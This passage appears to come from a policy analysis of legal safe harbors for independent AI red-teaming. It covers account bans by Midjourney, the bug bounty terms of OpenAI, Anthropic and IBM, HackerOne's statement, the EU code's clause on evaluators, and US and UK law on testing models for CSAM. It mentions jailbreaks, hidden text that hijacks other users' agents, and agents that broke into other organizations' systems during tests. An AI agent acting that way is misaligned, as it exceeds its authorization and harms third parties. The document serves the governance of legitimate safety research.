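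"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so an outsider cannot tell how many suspensions there were or how carefully the researchers had behaved. Its account of the field comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They thought that uncertainty about the consequences gave researchers an incentive to study less important risks, and they had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its research programs. The paper concedes that this sample leaves out people who never started because they feared the consequences, which might make the problem look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the authors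 were campaigning for a remedy, and they acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

### Two artists and Midjourney

Both public cases involve artists who tested Midjourney. The company banned Southen, and Marcus, who wrote up the copyright tests with him, says that it "retaliated" before the day was over. The Decoder reports that, according to Southen, Midjourney also deleted images from his account and removed him from its group on the chat service Discord. Longpre and colleagues add that repeated suspensions without refunds can cost a tester hundreds of dollars.

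Tim Boucher, an artist who also works in online trust and safety, found that an image generator's latest model readily produced nude images of people, against the company's rules. Boucher does not name the company in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, but The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* identifies it as Midjourney. Boucher says he published his findings because he could find no disclosure program, bounty or private way to report the flaw to the company. Two weeks later, a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it, and Midjourney suspended Boucher's account. He says he received no explanation and had no chance to appeal, although the comparison of the seven developers lists Midjourney as having an appeals process. A second journalist then confirmed that the flaw was still there.

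In both cases the ban followed bad publicity. The timing suggests retaliation, but a company that had just learned of heavy rule-breaking might have closed the account anyway. Boucher gave up the research because he feared opening a second account would violate section 1201. The Register of Copyrights later thought it probably would not.

The 2024 proposal probably would not have protected him. It requires testers to report before they publish, and he had nowhere to report. He also believed that companies ignore private reports and that the discussion should happen in public. A safe harbor based on a disclosure policy does little for people who test companies that have no such policy, and those companies are probably the least interested in hearing from testers.

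### The same companies since then

The largest developers now accept more kinds of reports, but they still treat ordinary jailbreaks separately. OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) announces payments for safety problems that are not security flaws. One example is hidden text that hijacks another user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for them. Its bounty for biological risks is open only to accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Paying for a report is also different from promising not to sue, and OpenAI's usage policy still forbids unsolicited safety testing.

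The bug bounty policy that Anthropic posted in May 2026 likewise puts jailbreaks out of scope, though it invites people to report them by email. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy. It keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, but will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows the guidelines. Because jailbreaks are out of scope, someone who reports one can't be sure that the promise covers her. The promise also doesn't protect her account. The 2024 proposal would usually let a researcher publish after 90 days, but Anthropic asks her to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it.

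According to *FLARE-AI*, Google's rewards program defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts reports on three, and sends complaints about forbidden content elsewhere. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still quoted Meta as keeping sole discretion over what counts as good faith. Stanford HAI described Cohere as allowing "intentional stress testing" if the tester properly disclosed it, again without an explicit legal promise. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* has since given companies standard wording to waive their terms for good-faith AI research, much as the 2024 draft did.

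### From a request to a mandate

The open letter published with the paper asked companies to act voluntarily. Three months later, some of its authors turned to Congress. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) report that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. The memo attributes this to cautious legal departments, which see no reason to offer a safe harbor that no law requires.

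The memo makes two main requests. Congress had already told the Defense Department to set up bounties for security flaws in the AI models it uses, and the memo asks that these also cover unsafe behavior. It also asks for a legal safe harbor for research on generative AI in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Senators Coons, Portman and Klobuchar had put the Knight Institute's text into a draft of that bill almost word for word, and the version Coons later introduced with Senator Cassidy kept a safe harbor for research. But the bill was about social media, so it probably would not have covered someone testing a model through OpenAI's API.

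Klyman and colleagues address the objection that more testing would be dangerous. They reply that foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway, and that secrecy has long been discredited as a form of security. This is too sweeping, because a tester who publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it helps people who could not have found it themselves. Their stronger reply is that a safe harbor covers only research done under strict rules, including the waiting period before publication.

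By February 2025, Stanford HAI was making a firmer demand, that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies do not adopt them. It noted that the European Union had already required protections for independent research on social media. Such a mandate could go further than the Knight Institute's bill, which would give researchers a defense against lawsuits but would not restore their suspended accounts. Congress could in principle order companies to reinstate researchers or hear their appeals.

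### Standard reports and a shared channel

A safe harbor does not help much if the tester's report never reaches anyone who can fix the flaw. Many flaws affect several companies, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, aims to address both problems. Longpre and Appel (2025) introduce it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

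Its main tool is a standard flaw report. A tester would identify the system, record when she tested it, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policies it violates. For bad outputs, she would also say how often they appear in response to relevant prompts, because a model's answers vary and the developer needs to know whether a failure is rare or regular. A new coordination center would pass each report to the affected developers, app makers and government agencies. It would set the delay before publication and handle companies' requests for more time.

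Under the 2024 proposal, the researcher had to be able to justify her conduct. In the 2025 proposal, Longpre and Appel ask companies to refrain from legal action when "there is no evidence" that the researcher broke the rules of engagement. If companies agreed, she would get the benefit of the doubt, and a company that merely disliked her findings would have no ground for a suit.

Under the proposal, companies would also accept anonymous reports, which is hard to combine with the earlier plan for registration. A company cannot match an anonymous report to a registered account, so an anonymous tester could not easily use that report to get her account back. A company could offer anonymity to testers who fear retaliation and registration to those who need to keep testing the same model for months, but few testers could make full use of both at once.

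Several of the same researchers have since built part of the system. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 existing channels for reporting flaws and incidents and finds that only three let reporters stay anonymous. The forms range from seven fields to 53. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Anthropic's earlier disclosure policy, replaced in May 2026, told researchers to report separately to each affected company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

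Their own tool asks six required questions and produces one report for many recipients. It was still a demonstration when they released it in July 2026, and it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* proposes a third-party clearinghouse that would also judge how serious each jailbreak is. Developers now grade the reports themselves, by criteria they do not explain.

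*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a safe harbor for testers whom developers invite as well. It would be written into the contract between the developer and the outside evaluator, who would lose the protection by departing from the agreed methods or scope. Evaluators might be less likely to soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit, but the contract would take longer to negotiate. An evaluator with a contract can negotiate these terms before testing begins, whereas Boucher and Southen had only Midjourney's standard terms of service.

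## Promises by AI companies not to retaliate

Companies that want to make the kind of promise Longpre and colleagues asked for can now use wording that others have drafted. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard statement for AI research that protects anyone who tests in good faith, but only from legal action. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, bans both legal and technical retaliation and is backed by a regulator, but it seems to protect only testers whom the developer has selected.

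### HackerOne's clauses

A company that adopts HackerOne's AI statement declares that good-faith AI research on its systems is "authorized activity". It promises to exempt the research "on a limited basis" from any of its terms that would interfere. It also promises not to sue or report the tester, even if she bypassed technical protections. If somebody else takes legal action against her, it promises to make known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and the company has the information.

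HackerOne has offered similar wording for security research since 2022 in its *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which uses the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research almost word for word. The AI statement changes that definition in several places.

| Point | 2022 standard, security research | 2026 statement, AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester looks for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" |
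| Her purpose | Solely good-faith testing, investigation or correction | Good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction, without the word "solely" |
| Whose security or safety her findings must mainly promote | That class of devices or services, or their users | The AI system in question, or its users |
| The company's own terms | It waives those that conflict with the standard | It exempts the research "on a limited basis" |
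| What she owes the company | A good-faith effort to follow its program guidelines | A report |

The phrase "unintended outcome" matters most. It covers the Korean exercise on university stereotypes, which the 2022 standard might not, and it should cover most jailbreaks too. It fits less well when the developer wants the outcome. If a company designs a companion chatbot to keep lonely users from logging off, a tester who documents the harm has found something intended and would still have to argue that it is a "flaw".

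Dropping "solely" helps journalists and academics, who usually want to publish their findings as well as get the problem fixed. The change in whom the findings must help is less welcome, because the people an AI system harms are often not its users. For example, job applicants ranked unfairly by an employer's hiring assistant may never see it. The 2026 wording is narrower than it needed to be, though a court would probably interpret it generously, since a fairer hiring assistant is arguably a safer one.

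The reporting condition could cause more trouble. HackerOne advises in its guide to the two standards that protection should apply by default, and warns that tying it to terms that researchers accept when they submit a report makes it unclear whether earlier testing is covered. Yet the AI statement covers only research "reported to us while this program is active". A tester who finds nothing wrong with a chatbot has no flaw to report, although she may have broken the same terms of service as someone who found one. She could report that she found nothing, but few people would think to do so.

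HackerOne also lists conduct that may fall outside the definition: withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product. If OpenEvidence's allegations are true, the last item would probably exclude the competitors it sued.

Two further principles in the guide would help testers a good deal. A company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the tester disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. But neither principle appears in the AI statement itself, so a tester relying on them would first have to show that the company had also accepted the guide.

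The statement also contains no promise about accounts. A tester might reasonably argue that a company that has exempted her from its terms cannot ban her for breaking them, but she could lose weeks of work before anyone accepted that argument.

### Adoption, and what HackerOne gains

HackerOne (2026) announced the AI statement without naming any company that had adopted it. When it launched the 2022 standard, by contrast, it quoted an engineer at GitLab, a software company, who was "pleased to adopt" it. The 2026 announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers need not adopt either standard. Anthropic's own bounty policy gives the company sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which HackerOne's guide advises against. Testers can check a particular program by looking for a badge on its HackerOne page.

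Adoption of the 2022 standard suggests that the new AI standard may spread slowly. HackerOne calls the older standard widely adopted and turns it on by default for new programs, whereas companies have to opt in to the AI standard. Yet pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), written for people who hunt bugs with automated tools, found that only 29 percent of the programs in HackerOne's public directory had adopted the older standard. It also found that nearly a quarter of programs had paused submissions. Both standards apply only while a program is active, and it may be unclear to testers whether a paused program counts.

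HackerOne has a commercial interest in the statement. It sells AI red-teaming, offers the statement to its customers, and has raised $159 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). HackerOne needs testers to feel safe enough to work, but it also needs corporate lawyers to approve the wording, which may explain qualifications such as "on a limited basis".

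Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, thinks other security firms could sell red-teaming services and certifications based on the framework. He also expects it to shield them from much of the liability if something goes wrong. This overstates the protection, because the statement restrains only the company that adopts it. If a hired firm crashed an airline's chatbot and stranded passengers, the statement wouldn't stop the passengers from suing the firm.

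### The EU code's clause on evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

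The clause on retaliation is in Measure 3.5, which deals with monitoring a model after its release. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
- that version's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning the model writes out before it answers
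- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards

Access to a version with few safeguards is a considerable concession. Outsiders often jailbreak a model to find out what it could do if its safeguards failed, and an evaluator with this version can test this without a jailbreak. The developer also must not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission. But it can withhold all this access if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" on the risk in question, under criteria in an appendix.

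Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. An evaluator keeps this protection as long as she:

- does not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without express permission
- does not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if she does access such data, collects only what is necessary, does not spread it, and deletes it as soon as the law allows
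- does not intentionally use her access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security
- does not use her findings to threaten anyone, although disclosure on a timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat
- follows the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

These conditions concern what the evaluator does, while HackerOne's definition also depends on why she did it. Conduct is usually easier to prove than motive, so the EU's approach should lead to fewer arguments about whether a company's critic can be acting in good faith. The word "intentionally" in the first three conditions also protects her if she makes a mistake.

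The clause does not define "technical retaliation", but the phrase would naturally include closing an evaluator's account or slowing her access. If so, the clause combines the two commitments that Longpre and colleagues had requested separately, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

It also limits how long a developer can keep findings secret. The developer's disclosure procedure must state that the developer cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Ignoring public holidays, an evaluator who reports a flaw on January 11, 2027, can normally publish on February 22. A 90-day wait, the usual period in the 2024 proposal, would last until April 11.

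The developer can take longer when this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception may be large, because the evaluators study systemic risks, and the findings that most deserve publication are also those where a developer can most plausibly ask for more time. Measure 3.5 doesn't specify who decides whether the extra time is necessary.

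A bigger limitation is that the promise protects "the independent external evaluators", which in context seems to mean people the developer has accepted. Developers must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, and may apply different criteria to each kind of access. The clause probably doesn't protect an artist who finds a flaw without having applied. It also may not help someone who studies stereotypes about universities, because a developer could say that her subject is not a systemic risk.

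### What signing means

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the clause on retaliation. Midjourney and Baidu, whose account suspensions came up in the section 1201 proceeding, are not on the list, and Meta refused to sign. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta thought the code restricted innovation, but that the company must still comply with the AI Act.

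A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not enter into a contract with testers, and it can withdraw its signature at any time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) describes the code as a way to demonstrate compliance with two articles of the AI Act. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Bristows' *EU AI Act General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, adds that the Commission may count a signature as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

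This arrangement resembles section 512, with the AI developer in the position of the internet provider. The developer accepts conditions that no law directly imposes, including tolerance of critics, in exchange for easier treatment under a law that could otherwise cost it a great deal. As *Cox* showed, such a bargain depends on the threat of liability. Here, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information.

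The Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026, through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and has also opened complaint and whistleblower tools. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

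Lawyers told reporters that an exemption for research may put that kind of testing beyond the AI Act. This objection is weaker for Measure 3.5, which concerns models already on the market. Even so, the Commission is not known to have acted against any company for retaliating against an evaluator, and such a case would be complicated. Banning an evaluator would break the code, but the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the act. The company could argue that it assesses and reduces its risks well enough in other ways.

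Much also depends on words that developers will interpret first, such as "adequate" and "suitable". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little control over, because developers still partly set their own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy to make those choices visible. For Measure 3.5, it would help to know how many evaluators each company has accepted and how many it has turned away, because a company with only two friendly evaluators would seldom be tempted to retaliate against either.

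### Three signatories' own policies

A tester who has not applied to be an evaluator has to rely on whatever the developer offers the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM all signed the EU code, but their public policies mostly cover security bugs.

On its disclosure page, OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". The page does not mention jailbreaks or harmful outputs and contains no promise about lawsuits, although it refers readers to separate rules for the bug bounty. Anyone who reports a security incident must share the information "unconditionally", so a tester presumably cannot withhold details until the company promises not to sue. OpenAI accepts reports of some other safety problems through its safety bounty, which excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

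OpenAI also runs a network of outside red-teamers, who apply to join. Johnson reports that OpenAI commissions each engagement and chooses who works on it, and that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Members have permission to test, but OpenAI decides what they examine.

IBM (2025) makes a fuller promise than OpenAI's page does, but only for security research. It treats research that follows its policy as authorized, waives any conflicting terms, and will neither pursue nor recommend legal action. Its definition of good faith is close to the Justice Department's, but adds "and IBM" to the individuals and public that the tester must avoid harming. The company probably meant harm such as damaged servers, but embarrassing news coverage also harms it. The policy also excludes phishing and "any other non-technical vulnerability testing". That phrase fits jailbreaks written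 in plain English fairly well, though the drafters may have been thinking of testers who trick employees into letting them in.

| Document | Jailbreaks and harmful outputs | Promise about accounts | Wait before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's AI statement | Covered, as a "flaw" or "unintended outcome" | None | No set period |
| EU code, Measure 3.5 | Covered for selected evaluators, if they bear on systemic risk | Yes, as "technical retaliation" | At most 30 business days, with exceptions |
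| Anthropic's bounty policy | Out of scope, though it takes reports of jailbreaks by email | None | Until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| OpenAI's disclosure page | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned |
| IBM's policy | Not covered | None | A "reasonable" time that IBM defines, ideally 30 days after a fix |

Anthropic's entry in the last column seems inconsistent with its signature on the EU code, under which a developer's public disclosure procedure should contain the limit of 30 business days. Anthropic may have a separate procedure for evaluators. If it doesn't, an evaluator who wanted to publish after six weeks would face conflicting instructions from Anthropic. IBM's policy has no firm limit either, but the chapter applies to IBM only if it makes a model with systemic risk.

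The companies have a fair reason for treating jailbreaks separately. A security bug usually has a definite fix, but a determined user can find new wordings that get past a model's training almost indefinitely, so a company that paid for each one would have to keep paying. This is a reason not to offer a bounty for jailbreaks, but a company could still promise not to sue over them, and it would give up very little by doing so.

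### What a promise changes in court

A company's promise not to retaliate protects a tester most against claims under the CFAA. If the owner of the computer has publicly authorized the research, the tester had permission, and a company that sued her would be contradicting its own policy. GitHub's bounty program considers research that follows its policy "authorized" under both the CFAA and the DMCA, and GitHub promises not to take action over "accidental or good faith violations". HackerOne's AI statement mentions no statute. A court would probably reach the same result under that statement, but GitHub's wording leaves less room for dispute.

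Consent works similarly under section 1201, where bypassing a lock is unlawful only without the copyright owner's authority. A developer can give that authority for its own software but not for somebody else's film.

Testers rely on the company's waiver for protection against breach of contract claims. IBM's waiver covers any restriction that conflicts with good-faith security research. HackerOne's limited exemption for AI research is vaguer because the statement doesn't define the exemption's limits.

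Ordinary contract law governs whether a company can go back on such a promise. A tester could argue that the policy was an offer, which she accepted by doing the research on the stated terms. She could also argue that she reasonably relied on the promise, which American courts sometimes treat as enough to make it binding. HackerOne's guide calls a safe harbor "a binding commitment". No court seems to have ruled on an AI company's safe harbor, and the tester's arguments are good but could fail.

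IBM's promise applies "if you comply with this policy", so a tester who published a week too early might lose protection for the whole project. The 2022 HackerOne standard is less strict, requiring only a good-faith effort to comply with the program's guidelines.

Like the 2024 draft, HackerOne's and IBM's wording obliges a company to speak up for a tester if a third party sues her, but not to pay her legal costs.

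### What a promise cannot change

A company can withdraw its promise for future tests at any time. Anthropic replaced its disclosure policy in May 2026, four months after Johnson had quoted the old one. In the old policy, Anthropic supported researchers' "right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities" and asked to coordinate the timing. Someone whose project ran from March to June would have worked under both policies and would have been wise to keep dated copies of them. HackerOne makes withdrawal slightly harder for its customers, who must go through its staff to switch off the AI statement.

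Voluntary commitments also tend to weaken without anyone withdrawing them. In 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would allow outside testing before release. Stanford HAI later found that the companies had carried out their commitments unevenly.

Third parties are a harder problem, because few AI products belong to one company. Imagine an airline that adopts HackerOne's AI statement for a customer-service chatbot built on Claude. A tester gets the chatbot to reveal another passenger's booking, deletes her copy and tells the airline. The airline has promised not to sue her, but the statement does not bind third parties, and Anthropic, whose usage policy also applies to her, has made no such promise about the airline's chatbot. The passenger might also have a privacy claim against the tester, and the airline would then have to do no more than confirm, if the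 tester asks, that she acted in good faith. HackerOne names banks, carmakers and an airline among its customers, so testers may encounter the statement most often in arrangements like this one.

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors either, but in practice it gives a tester some protection from them. Under HackerOne's wording, the company also promises not to report her, and prosecutors may never hear of an intrusion that the victim does not report. If they did charge her with unauthorized access, they would have to explain why a jury should convict her of entering a computer without permission when its owner had publicly given permission. The company's permission does not help her against a law that forbids anyone to create or possess certain material.

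## Testing whether models can produce child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case of material that the law forbids anyone to create. A developer needs to know whether its image generator can produce CSAM, but an employee who tests this directly may commit a serious crime in the United States, even if her manager told her to. The developer cannot waive criminal liability or consent on behalf of the children the law protects.

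In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse (*AI CSAM Report 2026*, 2026). Many such images come from open-source models whose training data included photographs of real abuse, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), but models sold to the general public are also at risk of producing them.

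### Why the test may be a crime

Federal law treats an image differently depending on whether it depicts a real child. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at Stanford HAI, writes in a Stanford CIS post (2025) that using a computer to create CSAM of real children has been a federal crime for almost three decades. If the child is fictional, the First Amendment limits what Congress can punish. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography in 2002, and Congress then passed section 1466A of the federal criminal code. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that this section survives because it covers only legally obscene material. Pfefferkorn's *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) concludes that the Constitution protects some but not all AI-generated material of this kind.

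This distinction gives a tester little protection, because she cannot tell in advance which kind of image a model will generate. The face in an image may turn out to be a real child's. Obscenity depends partly on local community standards, which a jury would apply long after the test.

In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors used section 1466A to charge a Wisconsin man with making obscene images of fictional minors using Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. In 2025 the trial judge let the production charge proceed but dismissed the possession charge, because the Supreme Court has long protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed the dismissal. Anderegg was not a researcher, since prosecutors also accused him of sending such images to a teenager. But even if the dismissal stands, it would not help a tester much, because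 she would be generating images, probably at an office, and production carries a minimum sentence of five years.

Pfefferkorn's post argues that laws against AI-generated CSAM do not threaten the business of companies like OpenAI and Google, because the laws apply to the person who creates or shares the material, not the company that supplied the tool. This is much less reassuring for a developer's testers, who create the material themselves. Suppliers may also be at risk in Germany, where *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that developers, researchers and company representatives can face criminal liability for what users generate.

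### The narrow federal defense

The federal statutes contain a defense for someone who possessed fewer than three illegal images. The person must promptly and in good faith either destroy the images or report them to law enforcement, and may not keep them or let anyone else see them.

This defense suits an artist who is testing an image generator for violence and unexpectedly gets an illegal picture, but not someone who is testing for CSAM systematically. A tester who stopped after two images would learn little about how often the model's safeguards fail, and she could not show the images to the engineers who have to fix the model. The defense applies to possession, so it would not protect her against a charge of production.

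Good intentions alone are not a defense, because the offenses generally require knowledge but not a bad motive. A prosecutor might well decline to charge a company's child-safety team, and no prosecution of a good-faith tester is publicly known. But the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research covers only the CFAA, so a tester would be relying on prosecutors' discretion without any commitment from them.

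### What developers do instead

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which Pfefferkorn co-wrote, draws on interviews with 52 people, including platform staff, police officers and victims. It finds that legal risk is making it harder for mainstream AI companies to test models for this ability. Companies seldom discuss the subject publicly, perhaps for the same reason, so it is hard to tell how much testing they have given up.

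Meta, Microsoft and others nevertheless committed in 2024 to child-safety principles written by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children. The principles include red-teaming for CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but it has not described its methods. It may well have found ways to test without generating anything illegal.

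A developer can remove material from the training data, or judge from a model's lawful images what else it could probably make, but these indirect methods have limits. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in her team's preliminary results, a model could still depict a subject after the team had filtered out about 94 percent of the training data on that subject. Thorn relies on outside partners who are authorized to store and review CSAM, so when one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners' feedback. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said the organization would do more red-teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

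Law is probably not the only obstacle to testing, since a safe harbor helps only companies that want to test. In January 2026, after xAI's Grok had produced sexualized images of children, Pfefferkorn wrote in *The New York Times* that current law frightens companies away from testing because it does not adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blogger's response to her article, doubts that xAI was interested in such testing.

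### Proposals and laws in the United States

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal statute that would let AI companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter", or the president could issue an executive order. The department in effect published such a letter for security researchers in 2022. A later administration could withdraw the letter or the order. A company could also negotiate privately with the department, but that would not work for a whole industry.

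An offender might pose as a tester to exploit the protection. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors, which would stop most impostors but also exclude every outsider the company hasn't invited. Passing such a law may be harder than drafting it. Pfefferkorn has encountered the view in Congress that making this testing safer would help big technology companies that deserve to be punished.

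Arkansas already has a limited exemption. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences* (2025) reports that the state's governor signed a law in April 2025 banning the possession of computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child, with an exemption for good-faith AI safety evaluations. The Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1877* (2025) defines "adversarial testing" as work done in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer". Academic testing of a company's model without the company's cooperation would not meet that definition. A state exemption also does not protect testers from federal charges, even if they work for the developer.

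Congress has shown some willingness to protect people who handle this material for a good purpose. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would shield approved cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. The companies would have to meet security requirements and have a contract with the agency (BillTrack50, *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, 2025). The bill does not cover testers, but it relies on prior approval, much like the United Kingdom's current proposal for testers.

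### The British testing defense

The British government announced its plan on November 12, 2025. That day, Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, wrote to the opposition that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI could produce CSAM, or faced significant legal risk if they did (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The Crime and Policing Bill already included a power to authorize tests of software for generating such images. Hanson's amendment replaced it with a broader power that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children.

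The bill became law on April 29, 2026. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Secretary of State (a senior government minister) make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offenses. Testing qualifies if its purpose is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can be used that way. The listed offenses include making and possessing indecent images of children. They also include a new offense concerning AI models built to generate CSAM, so an authorized tester could examine such a model as well as an ordinary chatbot.

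British ministers' power to make regulations took effect on June 29, 2026, but nobody has a defense until they use it. They did not appear to have done so by August.

The Act describes testers only as "persons" whom the Secretary of State authorizes. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as examples. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office wrote for Parliament, adds that ministers could authorize civil servants, and describes the intended testers as organizations with a "legitimate need". A minister could also authorize an individual academic under section 111, but the academic has no right to permission.

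The Act sets no rules for how authorized testers must handle the material, but ministers can attach conditions to an authorization, either in the regulations or case by case. The memorandum justifies this flexibility on the grounds that the conditions will be technical and that AI changes quickly. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), a group will work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting researchers who might find the work distressing.

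The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization, and can charge fees to cover the cost of granting it and monitoring compliance. The regulations may also create a criminal offense, punishable by a fine, for testers who break their conditions. Hanson promised oversight and mandatory safeguards in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but do not vote on individual authorizations, described in the memorandum as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The Act does not provide for an independent supervisor or an appeal by a rejected applicant, although the regulations could add them.

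The defense permits testing but does not require it, so a developer can avoid learning what its model can do. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025) reports that the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory.

### Permission before the test or a defense afterwards

The designs differ mainly in who decides that a tester qualifies, and when.

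| Design | Who decides | When | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional defense open to all, as in the Knight Institute's draft bill | A court, if someone sues or prosecutes | After the research | Anyone who broke the conditions |
| Arkansas exemption | The developer, by agreeing to collaborate | Before the test | Anyone working without a developer |
| Pfefferkorn's suggested limit | The developer, by hiring the tester | Before the test | Anyone the developer has not hired |
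| British testing defense | A government minister | Before the test | Anyone the minister has not authorized |

The British Act uses the open design elsewhere. It makes it an offense to deal in software that generates fake intimate images, but, much like section 512, it protects a host that unknowingly stores such software and promptly removes it after learning what it is. The Act will also give people accused of possessing certain violent pornography a defense if they can prove a "legitimate reason" for having it. So Parliament was willing to judge hosts and possessors afterwards, but chose to have ministers approve testers in advance.

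The difference is easy to defend for CSAM. A host does not choose what its users upload, whereas a tester sets out to produce the material. The people she may harm are also not party to any arrangement between her and the developer. A model might generate the likeness of a real victim, and if that image leaked, it could circulate for years. Nobody could reliably recall it, whereas a host that wrongly removes a video under section 512 can put it back. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns that even wholly synthetic material may help to normalize abuse and lower barriers to offending.

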